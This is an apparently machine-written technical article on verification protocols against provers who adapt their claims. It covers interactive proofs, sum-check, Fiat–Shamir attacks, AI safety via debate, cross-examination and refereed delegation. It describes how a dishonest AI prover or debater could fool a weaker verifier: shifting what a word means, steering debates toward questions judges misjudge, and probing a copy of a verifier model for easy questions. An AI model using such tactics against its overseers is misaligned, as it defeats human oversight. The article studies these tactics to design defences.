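# Verification protocols against adversaries who revise their claims after each challenge

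## What changes when the party being checked can adapt

A verification protocol is a set of rules by which one party decides whether to believe another party's claim. The rules matter most when the claimant knows more, or can compute more, than the checker, as with a suspect and an investigator, or an AI system and the person who asked it for an answer. Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version, the interactive proof, since the 1980s, and AI safety researchers have borrowed heavily from that theory. Nearly all such protocols work by questioning, but the claimant hears each question before answering and can shape the rest of its story to fit.

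Twenty questions shows the difficulty. One player thinks of a word and the other asks yes-or-no questions to find it. Suppose the answerer never picks a word. She keeps a list of every word that fits her answers so far, and answers each new question in whichever way leaves the longer list. If the guesser asks "Is it a piano?", she says no and crosses out "piano". Her answers never contradict each other, so the guesser cannot tell from the transcript that she never picked a word.

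In a word-guessing game, a player who secretly changes her word must still pick one that fits her earlier answers, so each answer gradually narrows her options. If every question halves a list of 100,000 words, she has only one word left after 17 questions, whether or not she cheated. Real disputes can seldom be narrowed this way, because nobody can list everything a vague sentence might later turn out to have meant.

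AI chat systems can revise their claims with no intent to cheat. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight language models host Hangman, where the host picks a secret word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. Plain chat models passed in 2 to 12% of games. Chat systems usually discard private reasoning between turns, so each reply depends only on the visible conversation, which fits many words. With a private notepad that carried over between turns, the same models passed in 76 to 100% of games under the best design tested.

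The paper also gives a proof that an agent working only from the public transcript cannot both leave the word undetermined and answer from a fixed word. The proof assumes the host could have held any of several words, so it does not cover a host built to choose the same word every time.

### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of error

The prover makes a claim, and the verifier, a weaker party, examines it. A challenge is a question or test that the verifier puts to the prover. After some number of challenges, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

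*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works through a case in which a language model is the prover and a conference organizer is the verifier. The model proposes a schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before asking any questions, the organizer lists all J requirements that a conflict-free schedule must meet. She then picks one at random and asks the model for the relevant records. If the schedule has a conflict, she picks a requirement it violates with probability at least 1/J. The model's reply can't change the result in that case, because the recorded times overlap.

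Soundness and completeness measure how good a protocol is. Soundness is an upper bound on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Completeness is a lower bound on the chance that the verifier accepts an honestly defended true claim. A protocol needs both, because a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

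Soundness must hold whatever the prover does, which experiments cannot easily establish. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which one language model defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, with a smaller model as verifier. The verifier accepted 12 of the wrong answers. When the prover was also instructed to keep up a convincing defense and told that its verifier was smaller, the verifier accepted 18, a difference that could easily be noise. These results cover only two strategies, and one that nobody has tried could fool the verifier more often.

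### How a prover adapts

A fixed prover settles its answer to every possible challenge before the first one arrives, so the order of the questions makes no difference and the verifier is searching a finished set of answers for a mistake. An adaptive prover chooses each message based on all the challenges and verdicts so far, so its answers can still change while the verifier is checking them.

Suppose the organizer finds that Lee, a speaker, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. A prover determined to save its claim has several ways out:

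- It can reinterpret a term. By "conflict", the model now explains, it meant two sessions in the same room, and speakers may always leave early.
- It can replace the step that failed. The model moves the panel to 11:00 and leaves the organizer to discover what else happens at 11:00.
- It can split the claim into subclaims that are harder to check than the original. Lee is free, it argues, because of thirty swaps among other speakers, each of which needs its own inspection.
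- It can learn from verdicts. If the organizer always begins with the keynote speakers, then over many schedules the conflicts that survive will be the ones in the workshop rooms.

Reinterpretation, replacement and splitting all happen within one exchange, where a protocol can address them. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the schedule, the records and the list of requirements stay fixed during a review. To move the panel, a model must make a new claim and start a new review.

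A prover needs many exchanges to learn from verdicts, and a guarantee about one exchange does not cover the whole series. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorems do not control error over repeated cycles of revision and review. If a single review accepts a false claim 5% of the time and errors are independent, a prover that submits 20 false variants has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

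Training is the extreme case of adaptation. A training process that rewards accepted answers changes the model itself, so the prover can adapt to past reviews without remembering them. Its answer can be the product of many thousands of earlier verdicts even if nothing in it responds to the current challenge.

### The debate game

A verifier that cannot find a flaw can seek help from someone who can. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge, who acts as the verifier. Both systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's win is the other's loss. The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, with the verdict as reward. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is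 harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter that could vary by setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two motivated opponents chose, not a full survey of destinations. The rules also directly address one kind of adaptation, changing an answer after it is challenged. If Alice responds to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska.

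The more exact version narrows a large claim to one small disputed piece. Say Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. She says there are 15 up to 50, which is correct, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second count. Alice must then split her 11 between two quarters of the range, and Bob challenges the false count again. They continue until Alice is claiming that a single number, such as 100, is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and test whether that one number is prime.

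Alice adapts at every step here, choosing each pair of numbers after seeing where Bob attacked. This lets her choose where the error will be but not remove it, because each pair must add up to a figure already on the record, and that figure has only one meaning.

When claims are looser, the freedom to adapt helps a liar considerably. Irving and colleagues measured this advantage in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only 4 or 6 pixels of each image. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. In one version, the liar had to name the false digit at the start. In the other, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and so could shift the lie toward whatever the revealed pixels resembled.

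| Pixels revealed | Honest player wins, lie named in advance | Honest player wins, lie left open |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The liar got the best of the nine possible lies in both versions, so the versions differ in when the liar must choose and whether the honest player knows which lie to argue against. Choosing late helped the liar more in shorter debates. Both players used a search program with full access to the judge, so these figures approximate strong play in a toy game and don't show how people would perform.

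### How far ideal play reaches

Complexity theory sorts questions into classes by the resources needed to answer or check them, and most proven results about these protocols involve five of those classes.

- P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time checker can confirm, such as whether a social network contains 300 people who are all friends with one another.
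- MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is like NP except that the checker may flip coins and run a small risk of error.
- PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP is NP scaled up, with proofs that may be exponentially long and a checker that has exponential time to read them.

A judge working alone in polynomial time can settle questions in P, and a judge who reads one submitted proof can settle questions in NP, which contains P. Irving and colleagues showed that debate reaches PSPACE, which contains both. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that ideal play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer. This holds because a debate has the same structure as a formula with alternating quantifiers, and every PSPACE question translates into such a formula. Alice wins if she has a first statement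 such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, with the judge saying yes at the end.

Strictly speaking, how much this gains is a conjecture. P versus NP is still open, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 3 December 2026). Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE either, though almost every specialist believes it does.

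A randomized polynomial-time verifier can settle any question in the complexity class NEXP by querying a prover whose answers are all fixed in advance. If the prover can adapt its answers, the same verifier can settle only questions in PSPACE. Cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved earlier copy of its opponent, is an attempt to let the verifier settle NEXP questions even when the opponent can adapt.

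A more serious reservation is that the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies. In the prime-counting game, Bob must know which half of Alice's count is false. The fastest method they cite for exact counts takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits, which is about 10^30 steps for 200 bits. If Bob only suspects that the total is wrong, he has to guess a half in every round, and he will probably end up in a range where Alice's figures are correct. An argument is called obfuscated when both sides may know it is flawed but neither can locate the flaw, and the theorem provides no protection against such arguments.

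Even unlimited debaters need enough time and a judge who can keep up. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simplified game in which each debater reveals one feature of the world per round and cannot misreport it, and the judge updates perfectly on what it hears. If there are at least as many rounds as features that affect the answer, ideal play yields the truth, because either debater can reveal all of those features alone. With fewer rounds, the truth is no longer guaranteed and the error can be large. Although debaters cannot lie in this game, they can mislead the judge by choosing which true features to reveal.

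The judge's last step is often a human judgment or a database lookup, which theorists model as an oracle, a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. Some well-known results no longer hold once an oracle is involved. As Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, questioning a single prover suffices for all of PSPACE, yet there is an oracle relative to which it fails even for coNP, the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers have short proofs. The proof of the PSPACE result rewrites the computation as a polynomial, which nobody can do for the inside of an oracle. The halving argument in debate still works because two debaters can narrow their dispute to one query, which the judge then puts to the oracle, though the result is only as reliable as the oracle's reply.

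### What to ask of a protocol

In debate, the prover sees everything before it answers. But the organizer in the schedule example keeps her record of checks private, so the model does not learn from it which requirements have already passed.

Once the review begins, the model cannot change the schedule, but it can still choose how to present the records and perhaps make an honest comparison harder to carry out. By contrast, a liar in the digit game who has not named a digit can change nearly everything.

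A promise binds a prover only if somebody can show the judge that the prover has broken it. In the prime-counting game, simple addition is enough to show this. When claims are worded ambiguously, the transcript alone may not be enough, and the verifier may need to rewind the prover, which means restoring it to an earlier state so that its next answer cannot depend on questions asked after that point.

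Anyone with the records and some patience can find errors in the schedule, but the judge relies on Bob to find errors in the count of primes. The judge's confidence in that count therefore depends on Bob being able to count the primes himself.

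## Drawing challenges the prover cannot prepare for

In the prime-counting game, the judge relied on Bob to say which half of Alice's count was false. The sum-check protocol, which Lance Fortnow and three colleagues published in 1990, replaces Bob with random numbers. The verifier draws one number per round, and a false total almost always turns into a false claim that the verifier can test alone. The prover sees each number only after sending the message that the number will test.

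### Checking a sum one variable at a time

The formula g = x1·x2 + x3, where each variable is 0 or 1, has eight possible inputs, and its values on them add up to 6. A prover announces this total, and the verifier wants to check it without doing the addition. Using a protocol for this is hardly worthwhile with eight cases, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100 cases, and the protocol would still take only 100 rounds.

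Both sides calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, so 60 + 50 gives 9. This lets the verifier put any number from 0 to 100 into the formula, although the sum still covers only 0s and 1s.

An honest prover leaves x1 open as X, adds up the four cases for x2 and x3, and sends the result, 2X + 2. The verifier tries X = 0 and X = 1, gets 2 and 4, and confirms that they add up to 6. It then draws a random number, say 5. At X = 5, 2X + 2 equals 12, so the prover now has to defend a smaller claim, that the remaining four cases add up to 12 when x1 is fixed at 5. The second and third rounds do the same for x2 and x3. Every variable then has a number, and the verifier can compute g itself.

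A cheater who claims that the total is 7 can't send 2X + 2, because 2 and 4 do not add up to 7. It has to send a different line, such as 3X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 5. The two lines agree only at X = 0. If the verifier happens to draw 0, the cheater is left with a true claim and can be honest from then on. After any other draw it still has a false claim to defend. Here is how the game goes if the verifier draws 5, 3 and 8:

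| Round | True line | Cheater's line | Draw | True value | Cheater's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 2 | 3X + 2 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 10X + 1 | 15X + 1 | 3 | 31 | 46 |
| 3 | X + 15 | 16X + 15 | 8 | 23 | 42 |

The verifier then computes 5·3 + 8 = 23. The cheater needed 42, so the verifier rejects.

Two different lines modulo a prime agree at one point at most. In each round, then, at most one of the 101 possible draws lets the cheater escape, so its chance over three rounds is at most 3/101, or about 3%. A large enough prime makes this chance as small as desired. The verifier must also reject any polynomial of degree above 1, because a cheater allowed to use degree 100 could send a false polynomial that matches the true line at all but one of the possible draws.

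### When the prover knows the challenge

Suppose the cheater learns beforehand that the first draw will be 5. It then needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7 and whose value at X = 5 is the true one, 12. The line 58X + 25 meets both conditions. Its values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 83, which add up to 108, or 7 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 315, or 12 modulo 101. After the draw, the cheater's remaining claim is true, so it plays the last two rounds honestly and the verifier is certain to accept, however random the later draws are.

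The same trick works for any first challenge except 51. Modulo 101, a line's value at 51 is always half the sum of its values at 0 and 1, so if the total is false, the value at 51 is also false, whatever line the cheater picks.

### Public and private randomness

The sum-check protocol is public-coin, meaning the verifier announces each random choice as soon as it makes it. In a private-coin protocol, the verifier hides some of its random choices from the prover, and for some problems hiding them seems essential.

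One such problem concerns two graphs, which are networks of dots and lines. The graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. A prover claims that they are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one graph, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. A strong prover can always tell if the claim is true. If it is false, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover is right only half the time. The coin toss must stay secret because a prover that saw it would pass even when the claim was false.

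Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, showed that the verifier does not need to keep its random choices secret. Their method turns any private-coin proof into a public-coin one, adding only a constant number of rounds. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, explain the method with the two graphs. A graph with six dots and no symmetries has 720 different relabellings. Two such graphs have 1,440 between them if they are not isomorphic, but only 720 if they are, because the two lists are then the same. So to prove that the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover only needs to show that the combined list is long.

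To test this, the verifier publicly draws a random hash function, which assigns each graph one of, say, 4,096 numbers, and a random target number. The prover must produce a relabelled graph that hashes to the target. It can do so at least 28% of the time if it has 1,440 graphs to choose from, and at most 18% of the time if it has 720. Repeating the test lets the verifier tell the two cases apart, even though the prover knows everything the verifier knows, because the prover can't change how many relabelled graphs exist.

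The public-coin version requires more work from the honest prover. In the private-coin version it only has to recognize a graph, but in the public-coin version it has to search through all the relabellings for one that hits the target. Arnon and Rothblum note that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion can make the honest prover's running time grow faster than any polynomial. Extending a result by Salil Vadhan, they show that no general conversion that treats the protocol as a black box can avoid this problem. Their proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An AI system can do only a limited amount of computation, so it may help that a verifier that can keep a secret may need much less computation from the prover.

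### Letting a hash function ask the questions

A live sum-check convinces only the person who drew the numbers, because anyone who reads the transcript later has to trust that the draws came after the messages. The 1986 Fiat–Shamir transformation solves this by replacing each draw with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can then write out the whole proof alone, and any reader can recompute the challenges. If the prover changes a message, the challenges after it change unpredictably.

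But a cheating prover can now test claims before sending one. In the toy example, 100 lines add up to 7 and meet the true line somewhere. The cheater can hash them one after another, looking for a line whose challenge falls where it meets the true one. If the hash behaves like a random draw, the cheater has a 63% chance of finding such a line in the first round, whereas a live verifier would allow only one attempt. Practical systems use ranges of numbers so large that this search is infeasible, and cryptographers prove them secure assuming the hash function behaves like a random one.

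No real hash function is random, however. It is a short program that anyone can run, and the statement to be proved may also be about a program. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov exploited this by showing, in outline, how to build a program that computes the hash function itself, so that a false statement about the program can depend on the challenge it will later receive. Researchers already knew of protocols that failed under Fiat–Shamir, but had designed them to fail. Fenzi (2026) recounts in *How to prove more false statements* that the 2025 attack works on a natural class of protocols in practical use, whichever hash function they use.

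Fenzi extends the attack to proof systems that translate a program into equations and then prove something about them. He finds that the weakness affects any protocol in which a cheater can prepare an acceptable transcript before the statement is fixed. He also proves that systems using this translation can prevent the attack by computing the first challenge from the equations instead of the program that generates them. The new version is as sound as the underlying protocol for the equations alone.

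The security blog Schneier on Security, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), called the circumstances of the 2025 attack still highly contrived but noted that the result rules out any general security proof for Fiat–Shamir. This fits Fenzi's account, in which the protocols are in real use but an attacker of the kind he studies has to control the program's text.

A language model used as a verifier has much the same weakness as a hash function if it always asks its most likely next question. A prover with a copy of the model can privately try answers until it finds one that leads to an easy question.

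### Why the method fails for human judgement

At the end of the sum-check, the verifier had to compute g at (5, 3, 8), even though the original problem involved only 0s and 1s. It could because g is a formula. Any ordinary computation can be rewritten as a formula of this kind: "x and y" becomes x·y, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Adi Shamir's proof of the single-prover result for PSPACE, usually written IP = PSPACE, depends on this rewriting.

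Suppose one step of the computation is "a lawyer finds this clause fair". The verifier can number the clauses in binary and ask the lawyer about clause 011, but not about clause (5, 3, 8), because no such clause exists. Without a value at that point, the verifier has nothing to compare the prover's final claim with.

A proof relativizes if it still works when every party can consult an arbitrary oracle. Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites an earlier result that the equality fails with probability 1 for an oracle chosen at random. Since a human judge can be questioned but not written out as a formula, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) holds that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

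Barbara and colleagues prove that a protocol that avoids polynomials could not, in general, save the verifier much work. Suppose a computation asks an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Changing any single answer reverses the result. A cheating prover can pick one question at random, pretend that its answer is the opposite, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest prover would if that were true. The verifier notices only if it asks the oracle that same question. If it asks 1,000 of the million questions, its chance of catching the cheat is 1 in 1,000.

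They prove that some computations of t steps with a random oracle have no interactive protocol in which the number of verifier queries grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power. Debate avoids this limit only if the second debater knows which answer is false.

### Spot checks for robust computations

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) return to a single prover. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold. To get around the impossibility theorem, they try to check only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed.

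Suppose an AI system sorts 100,000 complaint letters by cause, as a human reader would, and claims that late delivery is the most common cause. If late delivery leads by 6,000 letters, changing 1% of the labels can't overturn the result, because each change narrows the lead by at most two. But the definition of robustness covers every possible input, so the tally counts as 1% robust only if no batch of letters it might receive would produce a close result.

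The cheapest protocol for such a computation has three steps.

1. The prover lists all 100,000 questions and answers and sends the verifier a short digest of the list. The digest comes from a hash tree, which allows the prover to reveal any single entry later and prove that it was on the list.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, run with the listed answers, produces the claimed result. The answers are now ordinary data, so this step doesn't involve the oracle.
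3. The verifier draws 2/ε positions at random, here 200. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts each of the questions to the human reader.

If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, the spot checks will probably find one. If 1% or fewer are false, the result is still correct. As in the sum-check, the verifier draws its checks only after the prover has committed to its answers.

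The digest is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against unlimited provers, but these have a new problem when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose that for every letter about late delivery, the reader must also say whether the courier was to blame, and the verifier asks for the 500th of these follow-up answers. The labels of all the earlier letters determine which letter that is. The prover can relabel one early letter to put the next late-delivery letter in 500th place, and the new list still differs from the true one in only one label. A proof that tolerates small deviations will accept either version, so the prover can see the verifier's selection before deciding which letters were on the list.

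To prevent this, the prover has to send a checksum of each level of answers at the start. A simple checksum could consist of two totals, the sum of the labels written as numbers and the sum of each label multiplied by its position in the list. Two different lists cannot match on both totals if each differs from the true list in at most one place. Chen and colleagues use a longer checksum of the same type, which allows for as many changes as the protocol tolerates. Very different lists may still share a checksum, but at most one list close to the true one can fit it, so the answer to the 500th follow-up is fixed before the verifier asks.

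The fourth protocol drops the robustness condition but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier draws a random point, queries the oracle once there, and compares the oracle's answer with the prover's. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so one comparison is enough. Any database can in principle be converted into such an oracle. But the oracle's value at a random point depends on every entry in the database, so someone the verifier trusts must compute it, and a human reader can't answer a query at such a point.

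The complexities below omit constant and logarithmic factors. The input has length n. The full computation makes ℓ oracle queries in d successive levels, and its longest chain of steps has length D. The protocols that hold against any prover accept a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ.

| Protocol | Holds against | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's running time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
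| Robust, no follow-up questions | any prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust, with follow-ups | any prover | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with a hash tree | provers limited to polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | provers limited to polynomial time | 1 | n | constant |

In the first three protocols, the number of oracle queries doesn't depend on ℓ. With 1% robustness, checking a million letters takes no more human reading than checking 100,000. But the running time of the first two grows with ℓ, so for a fixed ε they save human effort and may save little or no computer time.

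### Is human judgement robust enough?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so an output that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. For fragile tasks, they suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. If five readers each err independently on 10% of questions, their majority answer is wrong on less than 1%.

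Their leading example, however, does not fit the assumption. It is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so a single bad passage changes the verdict. Asking more people doesn't help much. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the contract's 1,000 passages, giving 5,000 answers. If all five reject a passage, changing three of their answers gets it approved. The computation therefore tolerates only two changed answers in 5,000, and at that level of robustness the hash-tree protocol needs 5,000 spot checks, compared with 1,000 questions if one lawyer were asked about every passage.

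Redundancy also assumes that people err independently. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes human biases as highly correlated across time and across judges. Five readers who share a blind spot will make the same mistake. The agenda adds that most practical computations have at least one fragile point, such as an early step that spells out what the question means. Engineers have theorems for building reliable computations from unreliable parts, but AISI lists a counterpart for natural-language arguments as an open problem.

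A low average error rate may not protect the verifier either, because the prover can influence what people are asked. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers judges who are wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people normally encounter. Trained debaters might steer a debate toward unusual questions that these judges mostly get wrong. Chen and colleagues' prover has less freedom, since the computation determines the questions. But if the prover wrote the contract, it also chose the passages that the lawyers will read. It could fill them with the kind of clause that lawyers misjudge, and the protocol would then correctly certify that the lawyers approve, even though their approval is mistaken.

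The protocol can also reject honest provers. The verifier rejects if even one spot check fails, and the model assumes that the human reader always gives the same answer to the same question. An AI system that predicts a reader's labels with 99% accuracy would pass 200 such checks only about 13% of the time. A usable version would have to tolerate some mismatches, which would reduce the margin that protects the verifier from lies.

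Someone also has to choose a value for ε. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure it without knowing the right answers. One respondent suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger expert teams that had more time. The respondent also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little, but conceded that this "isn't amazing".

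A protocol that brings back the second debater still needs such assumptions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) assumes that small changes in the inputs do not overturn the conclusion and that human input is good enough on the questions that come up.

Chen and colleagues have not yet tested which real oversight tasks are robust, and they name this as the next question to answer. Their protocols also require the verifier to have a full description of the computation, even if the verifier is too weak to run it. Someone who asks an AI system for a legal strategy seldom has a procedure for producing one, and Chen and colleagues leave that case open.

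## Holding the other side to what it said

Chen and colleagues' digest fixes 100,000 labels before the verifier chooses which to check. But a debater who argues in ordinary sentences can change a claim without changing its wording, by deciding later what one of the words meant.

A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when it tested debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one person defended the correct answer to a tricky physics question and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably tell who was right.

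The team then had the debaters split their arguments into short claims and debate one claim at a time, much as in the prime-counting game. But a whole argument had to fit into 250 characters, so the claims were often vague, and the dishonest debater could pick whichever meaning suited the latest challenge.

### One word with two meanings

For example, Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. These add up to five, so her counts pass the judge's addition test.

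If Bob challenges the first count, Alice lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Both lists look fine, but "between" includes the upper end of the range in one and the lower end in the other. No single meaning makes her whole argument work:

| Meaning of "between a and b" | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above a, up to and including b | 3 | 1 | The second count is false |
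| From a, but below b | 2 | 2 | The first count is false |
| From a, up to and including b | 3 | 2 | The number 5 counts twice |

With a word this simple, Bob could ask Alice what she means before he attacks. The physics debates were harder. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

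If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases because more of the ice is now under water. But this doesn't make the tub overflow, since the air no longer takes up room below the waterline. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The debater used the first meaning to defend the increase and the second to defend the overflow.

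The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but the explanation took up much of the 250 characters, and judges did not reliably follow it. Judges also could not simply rule against anyone who spoke vaguely, because honest debaters are vague too at that length.

Barnes and colleagues also describe a mathematical version. Two debaters disagree about the result of a computation that runs for exponentially many steps, and the computer's memory is too large to write out in the debate. The dishonest debater gives a vague description of the memory at the halfway point. In the first round this does little harm, because the start and the claimed end are both exact. The honest debater can work out which halfway state follows from the start and which one leads to the claimed end. They can then ask about a single bit where the two states differ and attack whichever half the answer makes false.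 In later rounds, the start and end of the disputed stretch are also vague. Each description may fit exponentially many exact states, and no short series of questions will show which half contains the error.

### Committing to every step of a computation

A party can commit to a huge memory state by sending a cryptographic hash of it, which might be only 256 bits long. If nobody can find two states with the same hash, the party can't later claim it meant a different state.

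Canetti, Riva and Rothblum used this idea in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer gives the same program to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the program's length, and the protocol works with any family of hash functions for which collisions are hard to find. They also built a prototype, Quin, that checks ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

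Suppose two servers disagree about a program with 2^30 (about a billion) steps. In the version that blockchain systems use, the dispute goes as follows.

1. Each server hashes the machine's full state after every step, builds a hash tree from these hashes, and sends the referee the root of the tree. It also proves that the first state in the tree is the agreed starting point.
2. The referee asks both servers for the hash at the halfway step. If the hashes match, the first disagreement comes later. If they differ, it comes at that step or earlier.
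3. The referee repeats this on the half that contains the first disagreement. After 10 rounds the disputed stretch is 1,048,576 steps long, after 20 rounds it is 1,024, and after 30 rounds it is a single step.
4. The servers now agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The referee gets the few memory cells that the step uses, checks them against the agreed hash, and carries out the step itself.

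Doubling the program's length adds only one round to the search. The dishonest server can choose where its false history departs from the true one, but only before the search begins.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains why a tournament with many parties can't rely on each party stating only its final result and then answering questions about the halfway points as they come up. The parties are free to lie during the search, so a saboteur could enter with the correct result, give a false halfway state, and lose on purpose, eliminating the correct result. If everyone has to send the root of a full hash tree first, the saboteur's false history has a different root from the honest one, so its defeat doesn't affect the honest claim.

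Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it, settles disputes this way. Anyone who thinks a result is wrong has seven days to challenge it (Felten and Jordan, *BOLD, Permissionless Validation for Arbitrum Chains*, 2023). The parties narrow their dispute to one block of transactions, then to one instruction within it, which Ethereum judges (Arbitrum, *Overview of BoLD*). The protocol, BoLD, went live on Ethereum on 12 February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker who got a false claim confirmed could steal about $10 billion.

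### How long a loser can stall

A party that is sure to lose can still harm users by answering slowly, because they may have to wait for their money until the dispute ends. A chess clock limits this delay. Each side's clock runs only while that side has to move, and a side whose clock runs out loses. If the honest side answers promptly, the dispute lasts little longer than the other side's clock allows.

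An attacker could delay a dispute by making many false claims. If the honest side had to defeat ten of them one after another, and each opponent could stall for a week, the dispute would take ten weeks. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol designed to resist this by putting all the conflicting claims into a single contest, so the clocks run at the same time. Blockworks, a trade publication, reported an upper bound of seven days if at least one validator is honest.

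The time limit can also hurt the honest side, because an attacker who kept the honest side's moves off the blockchain for long enough would win, even with a false claim. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* puts the one-week period at about 50,000 blocks and the number of moves an honest party needs at about 60 or fewer. The honest side therefore has many blocks in which to record its moves, but the guarantee still assumes that the attacker can't keep them out of nearly all of those blocks.

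A referee can use this method only if the dispute is about a program whose individual steps the referee can carry out. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that competing parties already use one such protocol commercially, but that known protocols do not seem to apply directly to checking the properties of a black box, such as a machine-learning model. Hashing helps even less with the iceberg argument, because a debater who hashes the sentence "its displacement increases" fixes only the words and can still choose what they mean.

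### Questioning an earlier copy

If a debater has to say what she means before she knows which claim her opponent will attack, she can't tailor the meaning to the attack. With an AI debater, the judge can arrange this even after the attack. Under the rule in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, the system saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of what came after the statement, and quote its answers to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only if somebody quotes it.

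In the prime example, the system saves a copy of Alice after she gives her two counts. Bob asks this copy to define "between 5 and 10" using "less than" and "greater than". In the sample debate by Barnes and colleagues, the copy answers that it means above 5 and up to 10. Bob then attacks the second count, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5 but not 10, he would have attacked the first count. If it had included both numbers, he would have pointed out that Alice counts 5 twice.

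Alice's copies could also answer at random, so that Bob wouldn't know which meaning to expect. But the rules let him put the same question to about ten fresh copies and show the judge any of their answers. If each copy is equally likely to choose either of two meanings, ten answers will include both with a probability of 99.8%, and Bob can quote the contradiction.

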